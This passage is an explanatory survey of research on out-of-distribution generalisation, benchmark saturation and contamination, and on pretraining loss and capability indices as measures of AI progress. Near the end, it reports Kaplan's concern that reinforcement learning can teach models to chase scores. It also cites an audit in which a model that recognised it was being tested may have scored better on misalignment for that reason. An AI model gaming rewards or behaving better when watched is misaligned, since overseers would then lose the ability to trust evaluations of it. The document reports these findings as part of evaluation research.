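On many tests drawn from a new source, models rank almost exactly as they do on the in-distribution split. If developers could count on this, they would hardly need a second test, because whatever raised the in-distribution score would raise the other score too. Much of the evidence is very strong, though it comes mainly from image recognition, where researchers have compared thousands of models.

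### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to deep networks, by plotting each model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on data from a different source. Many of the models were trained to sort CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into ten classes. These models were also tested on datasets such as CIFAR-10.2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had gathered by closely copying the original procedure.

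The points fell on a straight line once the researchers had rescaled both axes with the probit transformation. The probit of an accuracy $p$ is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability $p$. It is 0 for 50 percent, 2.05 for 98 percent and 3.09 for 99.9 percent. The step from 98 to 99.9 percent therefore covers about as much of the axis as the step from 50 to 85 percent. On these axes the line is

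$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+b.$$

| Training data | What the second test changes | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, same procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst-scoring region | 162 | 0.984 |
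| Rendered objects | Lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy usually dropped on the second test, but by a predictable amount. For CIFAR-10.2, the researchers also varied model size, training settings, training length, and the amount of training data, from 1 to 80 percent of the full set. Each change moved the models along the same line, which had a slope of 0.77. In this setting, a larger model or more data of the same kind improves both scores, and the gain in the in-distribution score predicts the gain in the other.

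A small piece of theory suggests why. Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y=\pm1$, and each input is $y\mu$ plus random noise of size $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has accuracy $\Phi\big(\theta\cdot\mu/(\sigma\|\theta\|)\big)$. Now let the shift replace $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these into the formula gives

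$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

Only the last term could scatter the models around the line, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$ because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it. With 100,000 dimensions and $\beta=\gamma\sigma$, the term is typically about 0.003.

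The argument fails if someone picks $\Delta$ after looking at the models. HANS was designed in a similar way, to target a particular shortcut. The argument can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the noise. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the $R^2$ was 0.44. When they added noise with the same correlations between pixels as real photographs, it was 0.93. This matches the two-class model's prediction, although real images are far more complicated than that model.

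### Accuracy above the line

If a line predicts most of the second score, the interesting models are the ones that miss it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80 percent on the standard test and 75 on the shifted one, and another that scores 90 and 76. The second model is slightly better on the shifted test, but it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. To separate robustness from ordinary accuracy, they fit a curve $\beta$ to the scores of standard models and define effective robustness as

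$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big).$$

A model on the curve has $\rho=0$, however accurate it is.

Across 204 ImageNet models, very few techniques meant to improve robustness raised $\rho$ on natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, and the gains were small. One network trained on 11,000 image classes was 2.1 points above the curve, and another trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above. A third, trained on 300 million extra images, was 0.23 points below.

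A positive $\rho$ isn't enough to make a model useful. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered inputs were on average 6.7 points above the curve on a test of similar video frames. But for one common architecture, these networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted test than the ordinary version, because their standard accuracy had dropped so far that the curve predicted low accuracy on the shifted test too.

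More data of the same kind moves a model along the curve but not above it. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes this as a general property of the natural shifts it covers. It places CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, well above the curve for ImageNet models. Uselis and colleagues similarly found that extra pictures of familiar combinations didn't help models with new ones, although they studied a different kind of shift.

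Measuring effective robustness also requires in-distribution scores that differ between models. Csordás and colleagues' four Transformers all scored 100 percent on SCAN's in-distribution test, so no curve based on that score could have predicted how much they differed on longer commands.

### What the line predicts near the ceiling

Suppose every model lies exactly on a line with slope 1 and intercept −1 on the probit axes. The in-distribution score then completely determines the out-of-distribution score. The last column below shows how many points out-of-distribution accuracy rises for one more point of in-distribution accuracy at each level.

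| In distribution | Out of distribution | Points gained per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 61% | 2.2 |
| 98% | 85% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 91% | 6.2 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 13.3 |

The last column comes from differentiating the line. The rate is $\varphi(z-1)/\varphi(z)=e^{z-1/2}$, where $z=\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})$ and $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It grows without limit as the in-distribution score approaches 100 percent.

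If two models score 98 and 99 percent on a 1,000-item test, and the scores are independent, they are 1.8 standard errors apart, so a careful researcher would call the models tied. On an equally long out-of-distribution test, the same models would score about 85 and 91 percent, or 3.7 standard errors apart. The second test separates the models and the first does not, even though true accuracies on the two tests are perfectly correlated. A benchmark can therefore saturate even when accuracy on the line holds.

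The line is also hard to use for prediction at this level. A measured score of 98 percent on 1,000 items is consistent with a true accuracy from about 97.1 to 98.9 percent, for which the line predicts 82 to 90 percent on the out-of-distribution test. Wrong labels add more error. If 1 percent of the answer key is wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 99.9 percent scores about 98.9, and the line predicts 90 percent on the out-of-distribution test instead of the correct 98.

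A high $R^2$ is weaker evidence about the leading models than about the whole field, because it depends on how widely the scores are spread. If models' probits have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the second test and scatter around the line by 0.07, the overall $R^2$ is 0.99. Among models that score between 97.5 and 98.5 percent in distribution, the same scatter gives an $R^2$ of about 0.43. Many of Miller and colleagues' plots run from around 10 to over 90 percent accuracy, so they are excellent evidence that good models outperform bad ones on new data, but weaker evidence about which of two good models is better.

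### Models that trade one score for the other

Sometimes the held-out score does not predict the out-of-distribution score at all. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that models must check for tumours, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

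A higher in-distribution score can even go with a lower score elsewhere. To see how, suppose a model judges a share $w$ of its pictures by the background and the rest by shape. The background gives the right answer on 95 percent of familiar pictures and 20 percent of new ones, and shape gives the right answer on a share $s$ of both. The scores are

$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}}=(1-w)s+0.95w,\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{out}}=(1-w)s+0.20w.$$

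| Accuracy by shape ($s$) | Judged by background ($w$) | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 63.5% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 90.5% | 83% |
| 90% | 50% | 92.5% | 55% |

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores depends on which models are compared, as well as on the data. Better shape recognition raises both scores, while heavier reliance on the background raises the in-distribution score by 2 points and lowers the score on new pictures by 28. On the same pair of tests, the scores will correlate positively if the models differ mostly in shape recognition and negatively if they differ mostly in how much they rely on the background.

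Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations for this reason. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten seeds and for one to ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, more passes tended to raise accuracy slightly at the hospitals seen in training and lower it at the new one. They then trained more last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed each group's members to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range. Accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the training hospitals, then fell.

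The falling pattern disappeared when the researchers kept only ordinary models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one chart. The remaining points formed a nearly vertical band, with similar in-distribution scores and very different scores at the new hospital. Selecting models by their in-distribution score has the same effect, because it discards every model that is less accurate on familiar data but more accurate elsewhere. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark paper that reported no correlation after tuning all its methods to in-distribution scores between 98 and 99 percent, a range so narrow that the experiment could hardly have revealed a trade-off.

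They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. One tests whether models can identify the subject of scientific abstracts from a different period, and another is an artificial set of bird photographs in which the usual backgrounds are switched. They do not know how common such cases are, and researchers were already using these datasets to study distribution shift. The trade-off is also not inherent to the task, since on Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the problem beat their best models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores.

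### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the type of object. With clean labels, networks that fitted the training set perfectly showed the usual positive correlation. When the researchers corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, networks that still fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test if their in-distribution accuracy was higher.

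To fit a wrong label, a network has to use something about the image other than what it shows, and such details may change in new data. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Suppose the classifier gives $k$ irrelevant features weights of size between $\tau$ and $M$. The shift moves those features against the classifier by a weighted average of at least $\gamma$, with random variation $\sigma$, and $C$ is the largest margin by which the classifier assigns any example to the positive class. If $C\le k\tau\gamma$, the chance that the shift flips such an example is at least

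$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=M=0.1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=\sigma=1$, the bound is zero for 20 irrelevant features, 71 percent for 40 and over 99.9 percent for 100. Many small weights that hardly matter on familiar data can add up to near-certain failure. (The bound covers examples on one side of the decision boundary. The same shift pushes examples on the other side further from it.)

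More training data does not necessarily improve out-of-distribution accuracy. At a fixed rate of label errors, a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with a linear model, in-distribution accuracy rose as the training set grew, while out-of-distribution accuracy fell.

Both the misleading correlation and the label errors seem necessary to turn the correlation between the two scores negative, since the misleading correlation alone did not. Label errors did not do so either when early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size kept the networks from memorising them. On COGS, by contrast, Csordás and colleagues' networks had lost much of their out-of-distribution accuracy when training stopped early. The labels there came from a grammar, so there were no errors to memorise with further training. A corruption probability of 0.5 is also extreme, and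 on coloured digits a low rate of label errors left the correlation between the scores positive.

### Averages over a mixed test set

A positive correlation over a whole test set can hide a large subset where the correlation is negative. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for such subsets in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to score lower. They used one group of models for the search and a separate group to measure the result.

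The chest X-ray models were trained on images from several hospital systems to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. Their accuracy on held-out images from those systems had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on 71,433 images from another system. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 images, the correlation was −0.60. The share of images without a finding was 39 percent in the subset and 38 percent overall, so a different mix of answers doesn't explain the reversal. In other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and 6 percent of a set of drawings.

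A correlation can be negative on 77 percent of a test and positive on the whole test because it measures how consistently two scores move together, rather than how far they move. Suppose that between a weak model and a strong one, accuracy falls from 70 to 67 percent on the subset and rises from 40 to 90 percent on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises from 63 to 72 percent. The correlation of −0.60 therefore shows that better models did worse on those X-rays fairly consistently, but it doesn't show how many points they lost.

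An optimiser searching for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the controls matter. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, which suggests that the method wasn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. The reversal weakened but persisted when the search and the measurement used different architecture families. Pretrained vision-language models without task-specific training showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to call this robustness, because both tests may be new to such a model, or both may have been in its training data.

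*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relationship can also bend into a moon shape when a spurious correlation links groups in the data. A popular method estimates accuracy on unlabelled data from how often pairs of models agree, because agreement normally follows the same line as accuracy. In this case agreement lay above the accuracy curve, so the method would overestimate accuracy. Two models that share a shortcut will often agree on the same wrong answer.

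A model that does better than its in-distribution score predicts may do so on only one test. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models of 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on small samples of sentence pairs from MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI. During training, they tracked the scores on seven other tests and subtracted from each the score that in-distribution performance predicted. The remainder is essentially the model's effective robustness at that point in training. The remainders rose and fell together for some pairs of tests and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently in different models.

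One of these models, OPT with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0 percent on MNLI after learning from SNLI, but only 49.7 percent on a paraphrase test where guessing scores 50. Larger models did not show more consistent remainders. The tests were all of one general kind and the models are no longer leading ones, but the result is a reason not to treat any single out-of-distribution split as a measure of overall generalisation.

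### New problems for old benchmarks

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, to measure how much leaked questions had raised language models' scores on GSM8K. People wrote the problems from scratch, without help from a language model, whereas GSM-Symbolic only varies old ones. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and aimed for a given number of solution steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. They then removed more problems to match the size of the answers in GSM8K.

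GSM1k is closer to CIFAR-10.2 than to SCAN's length split because it follows GSM8K's construction process as closely as possible. People trying to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8 percent of the time; guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems or 4.07 GSM8K problems, a difference well within the noise for 14 solvers.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
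|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.8% | 89.5% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Held-out scores on GSM8K predicted GSM1k scores well for the leading models, but less well for several smaller ones. Math-Shepherd was 2.4 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K and 7 points behind on GSM1k. Of the 63 models tested, 17 dropped by more than 1.96 standard errors from GSM8K to GSM1k. Even these 17 could solve many new problems, so they had not merely memorised answers.

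The prompt also affected which models dropped, though the general pattern changed less than the ranking of individual models. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with worked examples that did not come from GSM8K, and only 5 of the 17 models dropped by that much again. Another 10 still did worse on GSM1k, but by less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 to 2.3 points, while Math-Shepherd's stayed above 7. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from a gain of 3.1 points to a drop of 6.4, because the first prompt suited it so badly that it scored only 18.7 percent on GSM8K.

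Leaked questions explain only part of the gap. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger score drops, but the association was moderate. Math-Shepherd assigned them relatively low probability, and its score still dropped a lot. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training method passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems without including the problems. Developers can also adapt a model to a benchmark by choosing the version that scores best on it.

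They think the strongest models held up because they had learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen the originals. Mistral Large supports this because it is the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and its makers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But the 100 percent ceiling limits what these small gaps can prove. A model that solves 93 percent of new problems can gain at most 7 points by memorising old ones, so GPT-4o could not have shown a drop as large as Yi-6B-Chat's.

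Large and small models show a similar contrast when questions are reworded. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares accuracy on benchmark questions with how consistently models answer paraphrases. The correlation was 0.79 for models with 16 to 150 billion parameters and −0.51 for smaller ones. The negative correlation may arise because a weak model can be perfectly consistent by always picking the same option.

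### A second test that also filled up

An out-of-distribution test can saturate as well. CORE-Bench measures whether AI agents can reproduce published research. An agent receives a paper's code and data, gets the code running, and answers questions about the results. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the hardest version of this benchmark after agents nearly reached its maximum score. The corrected version has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. The best agent solved all of them, and several others missed only one.

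Nadgir and colleagues then built CORE-Bench OOD, which has ten tasks from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 agents, all using Codex CLI, software that connects a model to the computer. The agents differed in their model, its reasoning effort and the number of helper agents they could start. The top five scored between 89.5 and 100 percent, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the saturation carried over to new disciplines.

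With 19 tasks, a 90 percent score has a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of almost 10 points, so two agents would need to be about 19 points apart for the difference to be significant. The 12 agents got between 16 and 19 tasks right, a range of about 16 points. Comparing the agents task by task doesn't help, because three disagreements in one agent's favour are too few to be significant. The test therefore couldn't separate any two of the 12, including the top five. Telling a 90 percent agent from a 95 percent agent would take about 210 tasks, if their scores were independent.

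The 12 agents averaged 94 percent on the corrected benchmark and 91 percent on the new disciplines, which rules out a collapse such as a fall to 50 percent. But the correlation between the two scores across agents was only about 0.05. The agents' scores are so close together, and the tests so short, that this correlation is consistent with either a perfect underlying linear relationship or none.

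The researchers may also have raised the scores by the way they built the test. After these 12 runs, they inspected the tasks that agents had failed and removed five as faulty. It was right to remove them, but checking only failed tasks misses any faulty ones that agents happened to pass. The shift was also mild, since the new fields involve the same kind of work and any current model was probably trained on plenty of engineering and physics code. Changing the software through which the model works might have been a harder test. On the corrected benchmark, one version of GPT-5.4 solved 94.9 percent of the tasks through Codex CLI and 51.3 percent through a different program.

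### Which shifts favour which side

Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. With a mild shift, the two scores rise together. With a larger one, models that tie in distribution get different out-of-distribution scores, and with a larger one still, the two scores can move in opposite directions. With an extreme shift, every model fails. They call this ordering informal, and size can't be the only factor, because the CIFAR-10 models stayed on the line under fog but not under plain random noise.

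It probably matters more whether the features that earn a model its in-distribution score still work on the new data. They mostly do when the new data are collected in the same way as the old, as with ImageNet-V2 and GSM1k. A saturated score then largely means that the test can't distinguish the models finely enough, and a longer or harder test from the same source could also show which is better. But if the new data remove or reverse a coincidental pattern, as in HANS, more examples like the old ones won't guarantee that we choose the better model. The same is true of SCAN's length split, which requires longer outputs than any in training.

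Many real shifts are harder to classify in advance. Scores on satellite images from later years had an almost perfectly linear relationship with held-out scores. But on abstracts from a different period, there was a trade-off between the two scores, and the wide networks in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* improved much less on later data than on familiar data. All three tests changed the date, and only the results showed whether the models' learned features were still good ones.

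## Judging capability gains from scaling

People outside the leading AI companies rarely see a controlled scaling experiment. They see a table of scores for a new model, which usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data and training method at once. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their successive base models, which is closer to what scaling researchers study. A base model has been pretrained but not yet trained further to follow instructions or solve problems.

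### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To compute the loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a researcher takes a held-out text, looks up the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

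Probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give an average of 1.03. Another name for this average is log-perplexity.

OpenAI computes it on code from its own private codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI staff who consider this code a very good held-out set because they know it is not on the public internet. The files are new to the model, but the model has trained on a great deal of other code, so the test is close to a well-protected in-distribution split.

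Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt the measure as a common standard. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token of probability $p$. A loss of 0.904 nats per token equals 1.30 bits, and a loss of 0.761 nats equals 1.10 bits.

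机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on the debate, lists Pachocki's further reasons. A single number summarises a broad range of abilities, saturates less easily than an ordinary benchmark, and may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

The table gives some of OpenAI's figures. The last column is $e^{-L}$, the typical probability that the model gave to the right token.

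| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The differences in loss look small for models so far apart in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But loss alone doesn't show what a model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

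The loss is an average over every token, so a large change in one skill can be hard to see in it. If one token in 1,000 depends on a particular skill, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by only $\ln 9/1000$, or 0.0022. Similarly, a rare rule hardly affects accuracy on a random test.

### A sevenfold faster fall

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen much faster than before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives the plausible range as 4 to 10 times. At the newer rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the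 old rate.

Before the bend, the curve looked much like a plateau. Mowshowitz points out that the loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who took 0.90 as the floor of the scaling law during that time would have been wrong by at least 0.17, and the floor is still unknown.

Why the fall sped up is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, brought two years of research to fruition at once. OpenAI could then enlarge its training runs quickly because it had so much unused room to scale. On this account, the steep part of the fall is partly due to a backlog, and extending the line into 2027 would be a mistake. gw does not claim that this is certain, but proposes it as the default hypothesis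 unless someone makes a better case for another.

The measurement may also contribute. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, the average loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00 even though the model predicts the text equally well. An uncorrected change like this would have hidden real progress in the earlier period and made the later fall look more exceptional. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits having little held-out data of this kind.

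Anthropic's figures offer a partial check, since they come from a different test and only their trend can be compared with OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By early December, Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237, which is again a fall of about 0.02 a year. An unreleased model from November reached 0.225. Including it roughly doubles the recent rate, but unreleased models are newer by definition, so adding one only at the end of the series exaggerates the acceleration. Even with that model included, the rate changes by far less than sevenfold. This fits an explanation specific to OpenAI somewhat better than a general acceleration of pretraining.

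### Gains that the loss cannot register

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. They disagree about using loss as a limit. Pachocki proposes that developers commit not to pass certain levels of loss until they understand and monitor their models well enough.

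The first difficulty is that the loss measures the model before reinforcement learning. The next table combines the losses that 机器之心 reports with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises many benchmarks in one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
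| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points. The three Claude models also tie on loss, and their scores span 10.5 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

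These gaps come from training that happened after the measurement. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The pairs therefore show that a single held-out number can miss a large gain, but not that the models differ because of a distribution shift. Csordás and colleagues tested the same finished Transformers on short commands, where they tied, and on long ones, where they separated. Here one score comes from the base model and the other from the model the company later built by training it further.

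Kaplan's second difficulty is that a company near the limit would have an incentive to make its loss look worse than it is. As 机器之心 relates the argument, the company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Each of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the final product that customers buy. Making a model look weak on a broad capability index, by contrast, would require making the product worse or lying about it.

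The third difficulty is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and more intensive reinforcement learning. Kaplan suspects that this route is more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. The evidence so far is thin. In an automated audit of four Claude models that had the same later training, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan concedes that the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. This may partly explain its better score.

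Kaplan would keep the loss as an early warning and add capability measures taken after all the training is finished.

### How an index joins many benchmarks

An ordinary benchmark can't follow progress for long, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this. They used the S-shaped curve of item response theory, but for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model of capability $C$ gets a score $s$ on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$:

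$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

They fitted these numbers to the scores of around 200 models on about 40 benchmarks. Few models had scores on every benchmark, and the method doesn't require it.

In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 1. An early model took only the old one and scored 50 percent, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which we set to 0. A second model took both and scored 82 percent on the old one and 18 percent on the new one. Its capability is therefore 1.5, and the new benchmark's difficulty is 3. A recent model took only the new benchmark and scored 73 percent, which puts its capability at 4. The first and third models can now be compared on one scale, even though they had no questions in common.

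The new benchmark's position depends on the second model's estimated capability. If that model's score on the old benchmark is uncertain by a point in each direction, between 81 and 83 percent, its capability is uncertain by about 0.14 units. If it had instead scored somewhere between 98 and 99.9 percent, its capability could lie anywhere from 3.9 to 6.9, and the new benchmark's position would be just as uncertain. An index therefore needs overlapping tests on which some models score in the middle of the range, and someone has to keep supplying new ones. The simple formula also assumes a ceiling of 100 percent. If faulty questions hold every good model to 93 percent, errors in the answer key will appear in the fit as a limit on the models' capability.

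The index also has weaknesses that come from the benchmarks it combines. Ho and colleagues mention that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, that few benchmarks capture the complications of real work, and that scores depend on how the tester runs the model. For example, 机器之心 notes that in Anthropic's version the Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so small differences between the two companies mean little.

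### What one number leaves out

A single capability score fits benchmark results surprisingly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, to the 39 benchmarks then in the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variance, and every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight. The second is only borderline significant. It gives more weight to computer-use tasks than to mathematics and vision, and the five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models.

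This evidence doesn't show how much of the other half of the variance is noise and how much reflects distinct abilities. Many models had missing scores, and the analysis filled those gaps using the five most similar models, which tends to make the pattern look simpler than it is.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. A rising index would then reflect companies adding more tasks to their training distribution. In the deep world, but not the contingent one, a model should do well on a task nobody prepared it for. Testing this takes a benchmark unlike the models' training data, which outsiders can't easily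 find because they don't know what the models trained on.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on other measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. One possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other conditions. If so, the acceleration was real but narrower than the other measures suggested, though a single benchmark is weak evidence for this.

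A trend in the index can also combine several companies' histories. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) separates the record by developer. The industry's best score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but only OpenAI's models had sped up by then. Anthropic's rate of improvement doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, delayed. Someone who saw only the industry's best score might count two successive accelerations and expect a third, although each company sped up once.

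The index is even less reliable as a guide to work outside benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, considers forecasts that convert index scores into METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. At 80 percent success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times as long as Google's figure. Part of that gap probably comes from differences in how each group chose tasks and judged success, and the larger numbers were extrapolations. But a factor of 33 is hard to attribute to these causes alone. Internal research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and a score on one kind doesn't transfer unchanged to the other.

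### Giving every model the same preparation

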